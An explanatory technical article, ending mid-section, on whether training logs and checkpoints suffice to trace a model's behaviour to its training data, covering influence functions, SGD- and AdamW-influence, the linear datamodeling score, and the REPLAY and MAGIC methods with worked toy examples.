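# Can training logs and saved checkpoints replace the full training history when tracing a model's behaviour to its data?

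## What does training data attribution measure, and what is a full training history?

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. It starts from a query, which is a test input or a behaviour someone wants to trace, and gives each training example a score. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled examples and choose better data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also lists copyright compensation and tracing facts to their sources as uses.

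Examples affect a model during training, and the most detailed attribution methods follow the model through every training step. Most training runs save only a training log and a few checkpoints. The log records settings and events such as learning rates, batch order and restarts, and the checkpoints are saved copies of the model's parameters. Whether these records are enough depends on what happens in a training step and on what the attribution score should measure.

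### One update, and what carries over to the next

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Training changes them in a long series of small updates. For each update the training program draws a batch, a small group of examples, and computes the loss on each one, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. Last, it moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the simplest such rule, stochastic gradient descent, as

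$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L(z_{ki}, \theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters before update $k$, $\eta_k$ for the learning rate, $z_{k1}, \dots, z_{kB}$ for the $B$ examples in the batch and $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its output is θ. It is trained on an example whose correct answer is 4, and the loss is half the squared distance, ½(θ − 4)². If θ starts at 0, the loss is 8 and the gradient is −4. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 changes θ to 0 − 0.5 × (−4) = 2, which reduces the loss to 2.

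The trajectory is the sequence of parameter values, one per update. Each gradient depends on the current parameter values, so the same example changes the parameters differently early and late in training, and each change affects every later update.

Many models are trained with optimizers that also store information about past gradients. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced one that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. To compute an update, Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this with a factor that depends on the number of updates so far, so it must also store the step count. At the default settings, a gradient's weight in the first average halves about every seven updates, while the weight of its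 square in the second takes nearly seven hundred updates to halve. An example therefore keeps affecting updates long after its batch has passed, through averages that can't be recovered from the parameters alone. Two runs can have identical parameters at one step and different parameters at the next because their averages differ.

The optimizer state is everything the update rule carries forward besides the parameters. A copy of the model without it is enough to use the model, but not to continue training as it would have gone. In *Saving and Loading Models*, the official guide for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) tells users to save the optimizer state if they plan to resume training, and warns that such a checkpoint is often two to three times the size of the model.

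### From every state to the final model

A full training history would hold, for every update, the parameters, the optimizer state, the exact contents of the batch, the settings in use and every random choice the program made. For a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes per number, the parameters and Adam's two averages alone take 12 gigabytes per update, so 100,000 updates would fill 1.2 petabytes. Real records hold less, and they can be separated into four levels.

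| Level of record | What survives | What someone can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | Parameters, optimizer state, batch, settings and random choices at every update | Look up any moment of training |
| Resumable checkpoints with a complete log | The whole state at some updates, including the position in the data and the random state; a log of everything in between | Run training again from a checkpoint to recover the missing states, provided the rerun matches |
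| Parameter-only checkpoints | Parameters at some updates, perhaps with learning rates | Compute gradients at the saved moments and approximate the rest |
| Final model alone | The last parameters | Compute gradients at the end point |

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish three levels of access: to the training algorithm, to checkpoints, or only to the finished model. They call the last case ubiquitous, since anyone can download published models from platforms such as Hugging Face. All of these levels assume access to the training data, because attribution needs candidate examples to score.

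### Three questions under one name

Suppose the one-parameter model has a second training example, an exact copy of the first, and trains on one example at a time. The original moves θ from 0 to 2, and the copy moves it from 2 to 3. The query's right answer is also 4, so its loss falls from 8 to 2 after the first step and to 0.5 after the second.

**How much did the query's loss fall when training used this example?** It fell by 6 for the original and by 1.5 for the copy. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) start from this definition for their method TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The shares of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss, here 7.5. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes each share as credit for actual work done during training, in contrast to measures of what would have happened otherwise. Computing the credit requires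 the parameters just before and just after each update that used the example. When a batch contains more than one example, those parameters aren't enough, because all the examples in the batch move them together. Pruthi and colleagues then divide up the fall approximately, using each example's own gradient.

**How would this particular model differ without the example?** If we remove the original and leave the rest of the run unchanged, the copy moves θ from 0 to 2 and the query's loss ends at 2 instead of 0.5, an increase of 1.5. Removing only the copy also raises the final loss by 1.5. The original was credited with 6, but removing it has an effect of only 1.5 because the copy makes up most of the difference. Pruthi and colleagues object to removal as a measure because deleting one of several copies may change little, even though together they matter a great deal. Here, removing both raises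 the final loss by 7.5, while the two separate effects sum to only 3. The objection is a good one if the aim is to share out credit, but it doesn't apply if someone wants to know what deleting one file would have done.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this second problem single-model attribution, and makes it well defined by fixing the starting parameters and the data order so that only the data weights can change the result. This requires a complete training state from before the example first appeared, plus every batch, setting and random choice that followed. One can then rerun the training without the example, or estimate the result by calculus, as step-by-step methods such as SGD-influence do. The way the example is removed also matters. The retraining tests in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, deleted an example from its own batch, reducing that batch from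 eight examples to seven, so that later batches stayed the same.

Attribution can measure how removing an example would change models on average across many training runs, which normally start from random parameters. Suppose the toy model starts at 0 or at 4 with equal chance. If it starts at 4, it is already right, and removing the original changes nothing. If it starts at 0, the removal makes the model worse by 1.5, so the average effect is 0.75. Measuring this average requires the data, the training code, the settings and enough computing power for many new runs, but no record of the original run's trajectory. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that the average is the natural measure for someone who plants malicious examples in a dataset, because they cannot know the random choices of the future run and so design the examples to work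 on average.

Averaging over training runs can also hide a data point's effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and study how the whole distribution changes when the training data change. In a small synthetic regression, they found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the disagreement between runs.

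So one example gets 6, 1.5 or 0.75, and all three figures are correct. The difference between the last two shows where a saved history is useful. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction about a retrained model into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from randomness in training. No method can remove the second part while the randomness is free to vary, however well it accounts for the data, but that part is zero if the record fixes the randomness.

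### Retraining as the test

A claim about the effect of removing an example can be checked by removing it, training again, and comparing the results. Leave-one-out retraining does this for one example at a time. Hammoudeh and Lowd count n + 1 training runs for a dataset of n examples if training is deterministic. Otherwise, ordinary differences between runs obscure the effect of a single example, and halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many runs. The *LoRIF* test used only 1,024 short stretches of text as training data and removed 50 of them, one at a time. Repeating this with 50 random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices) took 2,550 training runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) compares the expected leave-one-out effect to the average treatment effect of a trial, and warns that a stable estimate may take an extremely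 large number of samples.

Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to build the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard measure. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, all of one size, and predicts the model's output on a query by summing the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The evaluator then trains a model on each subset, measures its real output, and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs. A value of 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no better than chance. The LDS is the average of these correlations over many queries.

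Suppose a method gives four training examples a, b, c and d the scores 5, 2, 1 and −1, and the output is the model's confidence in the right answer.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| a, d | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| b, c | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| c, d | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The method swapped the middle two subsets. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Four subsets give only a rough measure of the method's accuracy. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 trained models, and Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each.

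The LDS measures only how well the predicted effects are ordered. Multiplying all four scores by a thousand would leave it at 0.8, so a high LDS is not evidence that the predicted effects are the right size. Summing the scores also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, which is false for the pair of copies above.

Noise in the retraining also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance from random seeds with the variance from the choice of subset. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the seed variance was 3.43 times the subset variance. By their formula, even a perfect attribution would score a little under 0.5 with one retraining per subset, and about 0.75 with five. For the two language tasks they tested, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39, and with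 five retrainings the noise would barely lower the score. A middling LDS on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to retraining noise as much as to the attribution method, and scores from papers that used different numbers of seeds are hard to compare.

The usual LDS averages over seeds, so it tests claims about the average effect. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that the score cannot evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting parameters and data order the same in every retraining, so the same correlation tests the effect on one model. Crediting examples for what they contributed during training is not a prediction about retraining. A low LDS shows that such credit is a poor guide to the effect of removing examples, but it does not show that the credit is wrong as an account of the original training run.

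### Attribution from the final parameters

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the influence function, from robust statistics, to modern machine learning. This classic shortcut needs neither retraining nor a trajectory to estimate how the query's loss would change if one example lost a little weight and the parameters settled into the new minimum. For one of n examples, the estimated rise in the query's loss on removal is $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(\text{query})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(\text{example})$, where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. The derivation assumes that training has converged to a single lowest point. In the toy model, convergence would mean θ = 4, where the formula correctly gives zero, since the copy alone would also have brought θ to 4. But training stopped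 at 3, where the formula gives 0.5 and the true effect is 1.5. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that developers typically stop training real networks before convergence too, and that there may be no unique optimum to converge to. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke down the gap between the formula's estimates and leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, and found that calculation errors were a minor part of it. The formula closely tracked the effect of removing an example while keeping the model near its present parameters and predictions.

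## What does step-by-step attribution take from the record?

The influence function uses the curvature at the end point instead of the whole course of training. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) presents SGD-influence, which instead starts at the update where the model used an example and tracks the effect of removing that example through every later update to the final model. Researchers call this unrolling.

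### The derivation

Take two training runs with the same starting parameters, batches and learning rates. The only difference is that one run leaves example $z$ out of the batch at update $s$, while still dividing by the original batch size $B$. The runs are identical up to that update. Just after it, they differ by exactly the step that $z$ contributed:

$$d_{s+1} = \theta'_{s+1} - \theta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

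Here $\theta'$ stands for the parameters of the run without $z$, and $d$ for the difference between the runs.

From then on both runs process the same batches, but they compute the gradients at slightly different parameters. If the difference is small, the two gradients differ by about $H_k d_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of batch $k$'s loss at the current parameters. So each later update changes the difference as follows:

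$$d_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\, d_k$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In a direction with curvature σ, each update multiplies the difference by 1 − ησ. If ησ is 0.01, less than 1% of the difference remains after 500 updates. If the curvature is negative and ησ is −0.01, the difference grows about 145-fold in the same number of updates. An early example's effect can therefore nearly vanish or grow very large, depending on the batches that followed it.

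Multiplying all these factors together gives the difference between the final models. Its product with the query's gradient is the predicted change in the query's loss:

$$L(q, \theta'_T) - L(q, \theta_T) \approx \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla L(q, \theta_T)^{\top}(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

In the one-parameter model, the original example moved θ from 0 to 2 and its copy moved it from 2 to 3. Removing the original immediately changes θ by 0.5 × (−4) = −2. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the copy's update multiplies this difference by 1 − 0.5, leaving a final difference of −1. This is exact, because the copy alone would have brought θ to 2. The query's gradient at θ = 3 is −1, so the formula predicts that the query's loss rises by 1. The true rise is 1.5. The prediction is 0.5 too low because the formula's last step treats the query's loss as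 a straight line. The influence function at the same end point predicted a rise of only 0.5.

In a neural network the curvature changes with the parameters, so the factors are approximate too. They use the curvature along the original run, but the run without $z$ passes through slightly different parameter values. Hara and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. For other losses, their bound can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of updates. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) proved a bound that does not grow with the length of the run in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They assumed that the learning rate and the curvature both shrink during training, and that longer runs use lower learning rates throughout.

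### What each term needs

| Term | What the record must supply |
|---|---|
| $\eta_s / B$ | The learning rate at update $s$ and the size of its batch |
| $\nabla L(z, \theta_s)$ | The parameters just before update $s$, and the example as the model received it |
| $\eta_k$, for every later update | The learning rate at each update |
| $H_k$, for every later update | The parameters just before update $k$, and every example in batch $k$ |
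| $\nabla L(q, \theta_T)$ | The final parameters |

Every row also assumes access to the model code and the loss function. The row for $H_k$ is by far the most demanding, because it means that tracing a single example requires the contents of every later batch and the parameters at every later update, even if the example appeared only once. But the formula uses nothing from before update $s$, so tracing an example from the last hundred updates requires only the last hundred states.

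At each update, Hara and colleagues store the parameters, the learning rate $\eta_k$ and the indices of the $B$ examples in the batch. They then work backwards through the updates, starting with a vector $u$, the query's gradient at the final parameters. At each update they load the stored items, score every example in the batch by the dot product of $u$ with that example's gradient, times $\eta_k/B$, and then replace $u$ with $u - \eta_k H_k u$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian. Software can compute $H_k u$ directly from the parameters and the batch, so they don't need to form or store the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. If an example appears in several epochs (passes through the training data), they add its scores together.

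One backward pass scores all the training examples for one query, using compute that grows in proportion to the compute used for the original training. Each new query needs a new pass, which reads the whole stored trajectory again.

Storing indices is enough only if the model receives the examples unchanged. In their image experiments, Hara and colleagues randomly shifted the pictures by a few pixels and flipped some of them. The record of such a run must also include these random choices, because a flipped picture has a different gradient from the original.

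Hara and colleagues tested step-by-step attribution with a complete record and the optimizer that the formula describes. They trained tiny models on 200 examples, reran training without each example in turn, and compared the estimated ordering of the examples' influence with the actual one. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings. For logistic regression, which has a convex loss, the averages were between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For neural networks with two layers of eight units, they were 0.75, 0.45 and 0.45. The influence function, which uses only the end point of training, scored lower in all six cases. Even with the complete record, though, the estimates for networks were far from the retraining results.

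For larger networks, Hara and colleagues also tried storing and retracing only the last of 20 epochs. With 50,000 images and batches of 64, that means about 780 states instead of 15,600. This shortcut was about as good as the full method at finding examples whose removal lowered the error rate. In the main comparison, though, the retraining left those examples out of the last epoch only, which favours a method that retraces only that epoch. Bae and colleagues object that retracing one epoch can't show the effect of an example seen at the beginning of training, or in an earlier stage with different data. They also noted in 2024 that, as far as they knew, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters.

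### Why AdamW breaks the derivation

Developers train most large language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which is known as weight decay. With $g_k$ for the average gradient of batch $k$, the update is

$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_k^2$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta_k\lambda)\,\theta_k - \eta_k\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \varepsilon}$$

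The running averages are $m$ and $v$, and hats mark the averages corrected for starting at zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight decay, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

The SGD derivation began with the fact that removing an example changes the parameters by the learning rate times that example's share of the gradient, but this is false under AdamW. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and trains with Adam at a learning rate of 0.5, on batches that hold two copies of the example whose answer is 4. The first gradient is −4. Adam divides it by its own size, so θ moves by the learning rate, to 0.5. If we take one copy out of the first batch, the gradient is −2, but Adam divides that by its own size too, so θ still moves to 0.5 and the removal has no immediate effect.

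The removal does change the averages. At Adam's default settings, $m$ is −0.2 instead of −0.4 and $v$ is 0.004 instead of 0.016. At the next update both runs have the same parameters, batch and gradient, but the original run moves to 0.997 and the other to 0.989. The whole effect of the removal, about −0.008, passed through the optimizer state. SGD-influence applied to this run would predict −1 after the first update and −0.5 after the second.

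Evidence from real training runs supports this. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated each example's value by retraining on many random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.06. Scores built on the SGD update had a correlation with true contributions under Adam of about 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another. For their own Adam version, the correlation exceeds 0.99. But that version holds Adam's running averages fixed within each step and adds up the steps' separate contributions, so the figure measures how well it assigns credit for progress during training, not how well it tracks the effect of removing an example through to the final model.

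### Carrying the averages along

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version of unrolling for AdamW, which they call AdamW-influence. They make the change in the gradient instead of the parameters. At update $s$ they subtract a fraction of the example's gradient from the batch gradient, and ask how fast everything downstream changes as that fraction grows from zero. Three quantities respond: the parameters and both running averages. With a dot for each rate of change, the later updates follow

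$$\dot m_k = \beta_1 \dot m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)H_k\dot\theta_k, \qquad \dot v_k = \beta_2 \dot v_{k-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_k \odot H_k\dot\theta_k$$

$$\dot\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta_k\lambda)\,\dot\theta_k - \eta_k\left(D_k\,\dot{\hat m}_k - S_k\,\dot{\hat v}_k\right)$$

⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. $D_k$ and $S_k$ measure how strongly the step responds to each average, and both depend on the values of the averages at that update. A change in the parameters alters the next gradient through $H_k$, the gradient alters both averages, and the averages affect the parameters for many later updates. Removing the averages and the weight decay gives the SGD formula.

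AdamW-influence therefore needs everything in the table above, plus the averages $m_k$ and $v_k$ at every update, the number of updates so far, and the constants β₁, β₂, λ and ε. Both averages start at zero, so anyone with the parameters and batch for every update since the start can recompute them. If the record has a gap, the averages after it must have been saved.

Other optimizers need different formulas. For SGD with momentum, *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) carries parameters and momentum forward together, using the observed values of both. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) describes how four optimizers transform a gradient: AdamW divides it by its typical recent size, Sophia divides it by an estimate of the curvature, Lion keeps only the sign of a mixture of the gradient and its running average, and Muon reshapes the update to each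 weight matrix as a whole. Under Lion, the running average often determines the sign by itself, so adding or removing one example leaves that update unchanged. Choosing a formula requires knowing which optimizer was used, so the log should name it.

### How close the estimates come

Deng and colleagues sort the errors of unrolling methods into three classes. Configuration errors occur when the formula does not match the training procedure, for instance when it uses the wrong optimizer, batches or learning rates. Algorithm errors come from approximations, mainly from treating the effect of removing data as linear. System errors come from rounding and from graphics processors that add numbers in a varying order, and they affect retraining as well. They consider mismatched batches and learning-rate schedules easy to fix by replaying the recorded log, which is true if the log is complete and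 correct. They regard the optimizer as the main configuration error because no existing unrolling method fully handled AdamW for single examples.

The tests measured the errors by removing one example from one update and rerunning the rest of training. This was repeated for 200 examples in each image setting and 50 in each language setting, and the predicted effects were then compared with the actual ones by rank correlation. The image models were a small fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained on images of handwritten digits. The language models were GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B, both trained further from their published versions. SGD-influence here is the faster form that Wang and colleagues developed, which approximates each batch's curvature from the gradients of its examples. AdamW-influence uses the same approximation.

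| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| | 0.000001 | 0.833 | 0.948 |
| Convolutional network | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
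| | 0.000001 | 0.523 | 0.767 |
| GPT-2, 65,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence is better than SGD-influence in every row. On GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00005, it raises the correlation from 0.432 to 0.825 for the same training run and removals. The order flipped when Deng and colleagues trained the two image models with SGD. At a learning rate of 0.001, the fully connected network gave 0.707 for SGD-influence and 0.047 for AdamW-influence. So the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, and attributing an AdamW run with the SGD formula loses much of what the record could provide.

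The right formula and a complete history still do not guarantee a good estimate. At a learning rate of 0.001, which Kingma and Ba suggested as Adam's default, the corrected method reaches only 0.205 on the fully connected network and 0.090 on the convolutional one. At 0.01 it does little better than chance. The best figure in the table, 0.948, comes from a run that hardly trained. It had 78 updates, and Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most per update, so no parameter could move by much more than 0.00008.

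The one-parameter Adam run above suggests why high learning rates make attribution so much less accurate. After its second update, the true effect of the removal is −0.008. AdamW-influence, computed exactly, gives +0.015, which has the wrong sign. The record is complete and the derivative is correct, but the derivative describes a tiny reduction in the example's weight, while the removal takes out half a batch. In a real network, a higher learning rate makes each step longer, so the runs with and without the example move further apart and the straight-line approximation gets worse.

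Deng and colleagues broke down the error for the fully connected network by source. After they corrected the optimizer mismatch, nearly all the remaining error came from estimating the change in the parameters. Little came from using that change to estimate the query's loss, or from rounding and hardware. The optimizer mismatch made up a larger share of the original error at low learning rates and near the end of training, where the error from the straight-line approximation is small.

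Accuracy also depends on the horizon, the number of updates through which the method follows an effect. For examples from the last few updates, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates in this test. The ranking got worse for earlier examples, since every additional update adds error. In the GPT-2 results, with blocks of 256 tokens and a learning rate of 0.0001, the correlation fell from 0.672 on 131,000 tokens of training data to 0.327 on 262,000. By the stated batch sizes, that is a change from 48 updates to 96. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same doubling lowered the correlation only from 0.810 to 0.785.

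The runs in this comparison had at most 96 updates, while a pretraining run can have a hundred thousand or more. Learning rates usually fall towards the end of a pretraining run, and an example's effect may fade before the errors build up, so we can't assume the trend continues. But the study gives no direct evidence that unrolling AdamW works over a run a thousand times longer.

Some of the error on the larger models may have other causes. The fast form of AdamW-influence stores a matrix whose number of entries is three times the square of the number of parameters, which for a billion parameters would fill 12 million terabytes. Deng and colleagues therefore follow only a random selection of the parameters, and for the language models they average the scores from ten such selections. For the convolutional network, where they also used a selection, the correlation stops rising as the learning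 rate falls from 0.00001 to 0.000001, although the straight-line error should keep shrinking. The selection and the approximate curvature are likely reasons. The Llama runs also clipped large gradients to a maximum size, and the published AdamW derivation has no term for that.

### Estimating the error without retraining

An estimate that may be wrong is more useful if its likely error is known. Deng and colleagues derived a proxy for the error from the terms that the straight-line approximation leaves out. For parameter $i$ at update $k$, the omitted part has a size of roughly

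$$\eta_k\left(\frac{\lVert\dot\theta_k\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{k,i}}} + \frac{[H_k\dot\theta_k]_i^2}{\hat v_{k,i}}\right)$$

and the proxy adds these up over the updates. The error grows with the learning rate and with the square of the effect being followed. It is also larger for parameters whose recent gradients have been small, because Adam divides by their size. The second fraction comes from Adam's average of squared gradients and has no counterpart under SGD.

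The proxy's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, measured over 4,992 training examples in each of four image settings. A user can therefore use it to identify which scores to distrust most, but not to correct them, because it gives neither the direction of the error nor its exact size. Nobody has reported testing it on a language model. It requires one more curvature calculation per update than AdamW-influence and the same complete record, so someone with only a few checkpoints could not compute it as derived.

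Deng and colleagues used their analysis to choose training data. During training, they scored candidate examples by their predicted effect a few updates later and kept the best. The most useful horizon, or number of updates to look ahead, for the fully connected network was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. When they fine-tuned Llama on half of the candidates, a horizon of two updates gave a perplexity of 1.886, against 1.957 for scores traced through a whole earlier run. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Someone selecting data can choose a short horizon, but someone tracing a finished model's behaviour can't, because the horizon then depends on when the example appeared. An example from update 1,000 of 100,000 has 99,000 updates after it.

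Deng and colleagues also note that they studied only methods that rely on the straight-line approximation of the trajectory, that their largest model has about a billion parameters, and that they tested classification and language modelling but not reinforcement learning or image generation with diffusion models. In *OptiSelect*, Fan and colleagues found that scores based on AdamW's scaling picked better training data even when Muon was the optimizer. A score can thus be good for choosing data without matching the optimizer, so success at selection does not show that a method has correctly traced the effects of removing data.

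### What the record weighs

For a model with a billion parameters, each state takes 12 GB, including 4 GB for the parameters. Over 100,000 updates, the possible records differ greatly in size.

| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Parameters and both averages at every update | 1.2 petabytes |
| Parameters alone at every update | 400 terabytes |
| Parameters and both averages at 150 checkpoints | 1.8 terabytes |
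| Which examples were in every batch, at 1,000 examples per batch and eight bytes per index | 0.8 gigabytes |

Reading 1.2 petabytes at 10 GB per second takes 33 hours, and the backward pass of Hara and colleagues would have to repeat that read for each new query. The 150 checkpoints fit on one ordinary disk. The list of batches is smaller than one copy of the model, and the learning rates and other settings add almost nothing to its size.

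The states therefore take up nearly all of the storage, while the log, which is just as necessary to the formula, takes up very little. With 150 evenly spaced checkpoints, each is about 667 updates from the next. The log can supply the batches and learning rates for the updates in between. But the curvature of each batch, and under AdamW the response of each step, also depend on parameters and averages that nobody saved. To get those factors, one must either rerun training from the preceding checkpoint or approximate them.

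## Can checkpoints and a log recreate the missing steps exactly?

Checkpoints and a log can recreate the missing steps exactly if training is deterministic, meaning that the same state and batch always give the same next state, down to the last bit. For example, one can recover the exact state at update 5,300 by loading a resumable checkpoint from update 5,000 and running 300 updates with the logged batches and settings.

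Attribution makes this harder because the backward pass needs the states in the reverse of the order training produces them. For a run of 10,000 updates, restarting from the beginning to recreate each state would take about 50 million updates. Storing every state instead would take 120 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

### Rerunning the training in pieces

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a compromise, an algorithm called REPLAY. It divides the run into k equal parts and runs through it once, saving only the state at the start of each part. Then it divides the last part into k smaller parts and reruns it in the same way, and keeps dividing the last part until it is only k updates long. REPLAY saves every state in that part, does the backward calculation through them, deletes them and moves on to the part just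 before.

For a run of T updates, REPLAY stores on the order of k·log_k(T) states at a time and needs 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With T = 10,000 and k = 10, the logarithm is 4:

| Pass | Length of each stretch | States saved | Updates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 10,000 updates | The starting state | 10,000 |
| Rerun 1 | 10,000 updates | Every 1,000th | 10,000 |
| Rerun 2 | 1,000 updates | Every 100th | 10,000 |
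| Rerun 3 | 100 updates | Every 10th | 10,000 |
| Rerun 4 | 10 updates | Every one | 10,000 |

The total is 50,000 updates, equivalent to five training runs. REPLAY holds at most ten states from each rerun at once, so at most 40 in all, which take up 480 gigabytes instead of 120 terabytes. These counts exclude the backward calculation, which adds a small multiple of the computation in one run.

Existing checkpoints reduce the work. In the earlier example, 150 checkpoints in 100,000 updates are about 667 updates apart. One can rerun each gap once, saving every 26th state, and then rerun each stretch of 26 updates while keeping all its states. This takes two extra training runs and room for about 52 more states, or 624 gigabytes.

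The open-source attribution library *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers another trade-off, a schedule whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of updates while its disk use grows with the square root of that number. Engstrom and colleagues also considered running the updates in reverse, which would need no saved states. But even plain SGD is not reversible, and rounding errors cause problems where reversal is possible in principle.

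### What MAGIC does with the recovered states

Ilyas and Engstrom built their attribution method MAGIC on REPLAY. They give each training example a weight, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is removed. The metagradient is the derivative of the final model's output with respect to these weights, so it has one entry per training example.

MAGIC computes these entries with the same kind of backward pass that Hara and colleagues use, but over a state that also includes Adam's averages. Software differentiates the whole update rule automatically, so nobody has to derive a new formula for each optimizer. MAGIC also carries only one vector the size of a training state, so it doesn't require the approximate curvature and random parameter selection that Deng and colleagues used to make AdamW-influence practical to compute.

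MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its prediction is an approximation. It extends a straight line from the point where every example has full weight, so in the one-parameter model it makes the same error as the SGD formula.

The straight line can predict the effect of small removals very well. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS does not measure.

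Part of that margin arises because the test was about a single training run, and the earlier methods, TRAK and the influence-function method EK-FAC, do not follow one run's trajectory. But Quirke and colleagues also found a large margin with their own implementation, which scored 0.983 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.387 for the best of three other methods.

MAGIC was also used on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens, or about 1,000 updates at the stated batch size. The aim was to trace the model's performance on a biosecurity test to its training data. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that scored highest raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. These runs use far larger models than the 300,000-parameter ones in early unrolling work, but they are still short compared with pretraining,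 and long runs bring problems that exact states don't solve.

### Replay needs a smooth training run

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally useless, even though the training states and the derivative calculations were correct. The final model varied so erratically with small changes in the training setup that the metagradient for one setup did not predict the result of a slightly different one.

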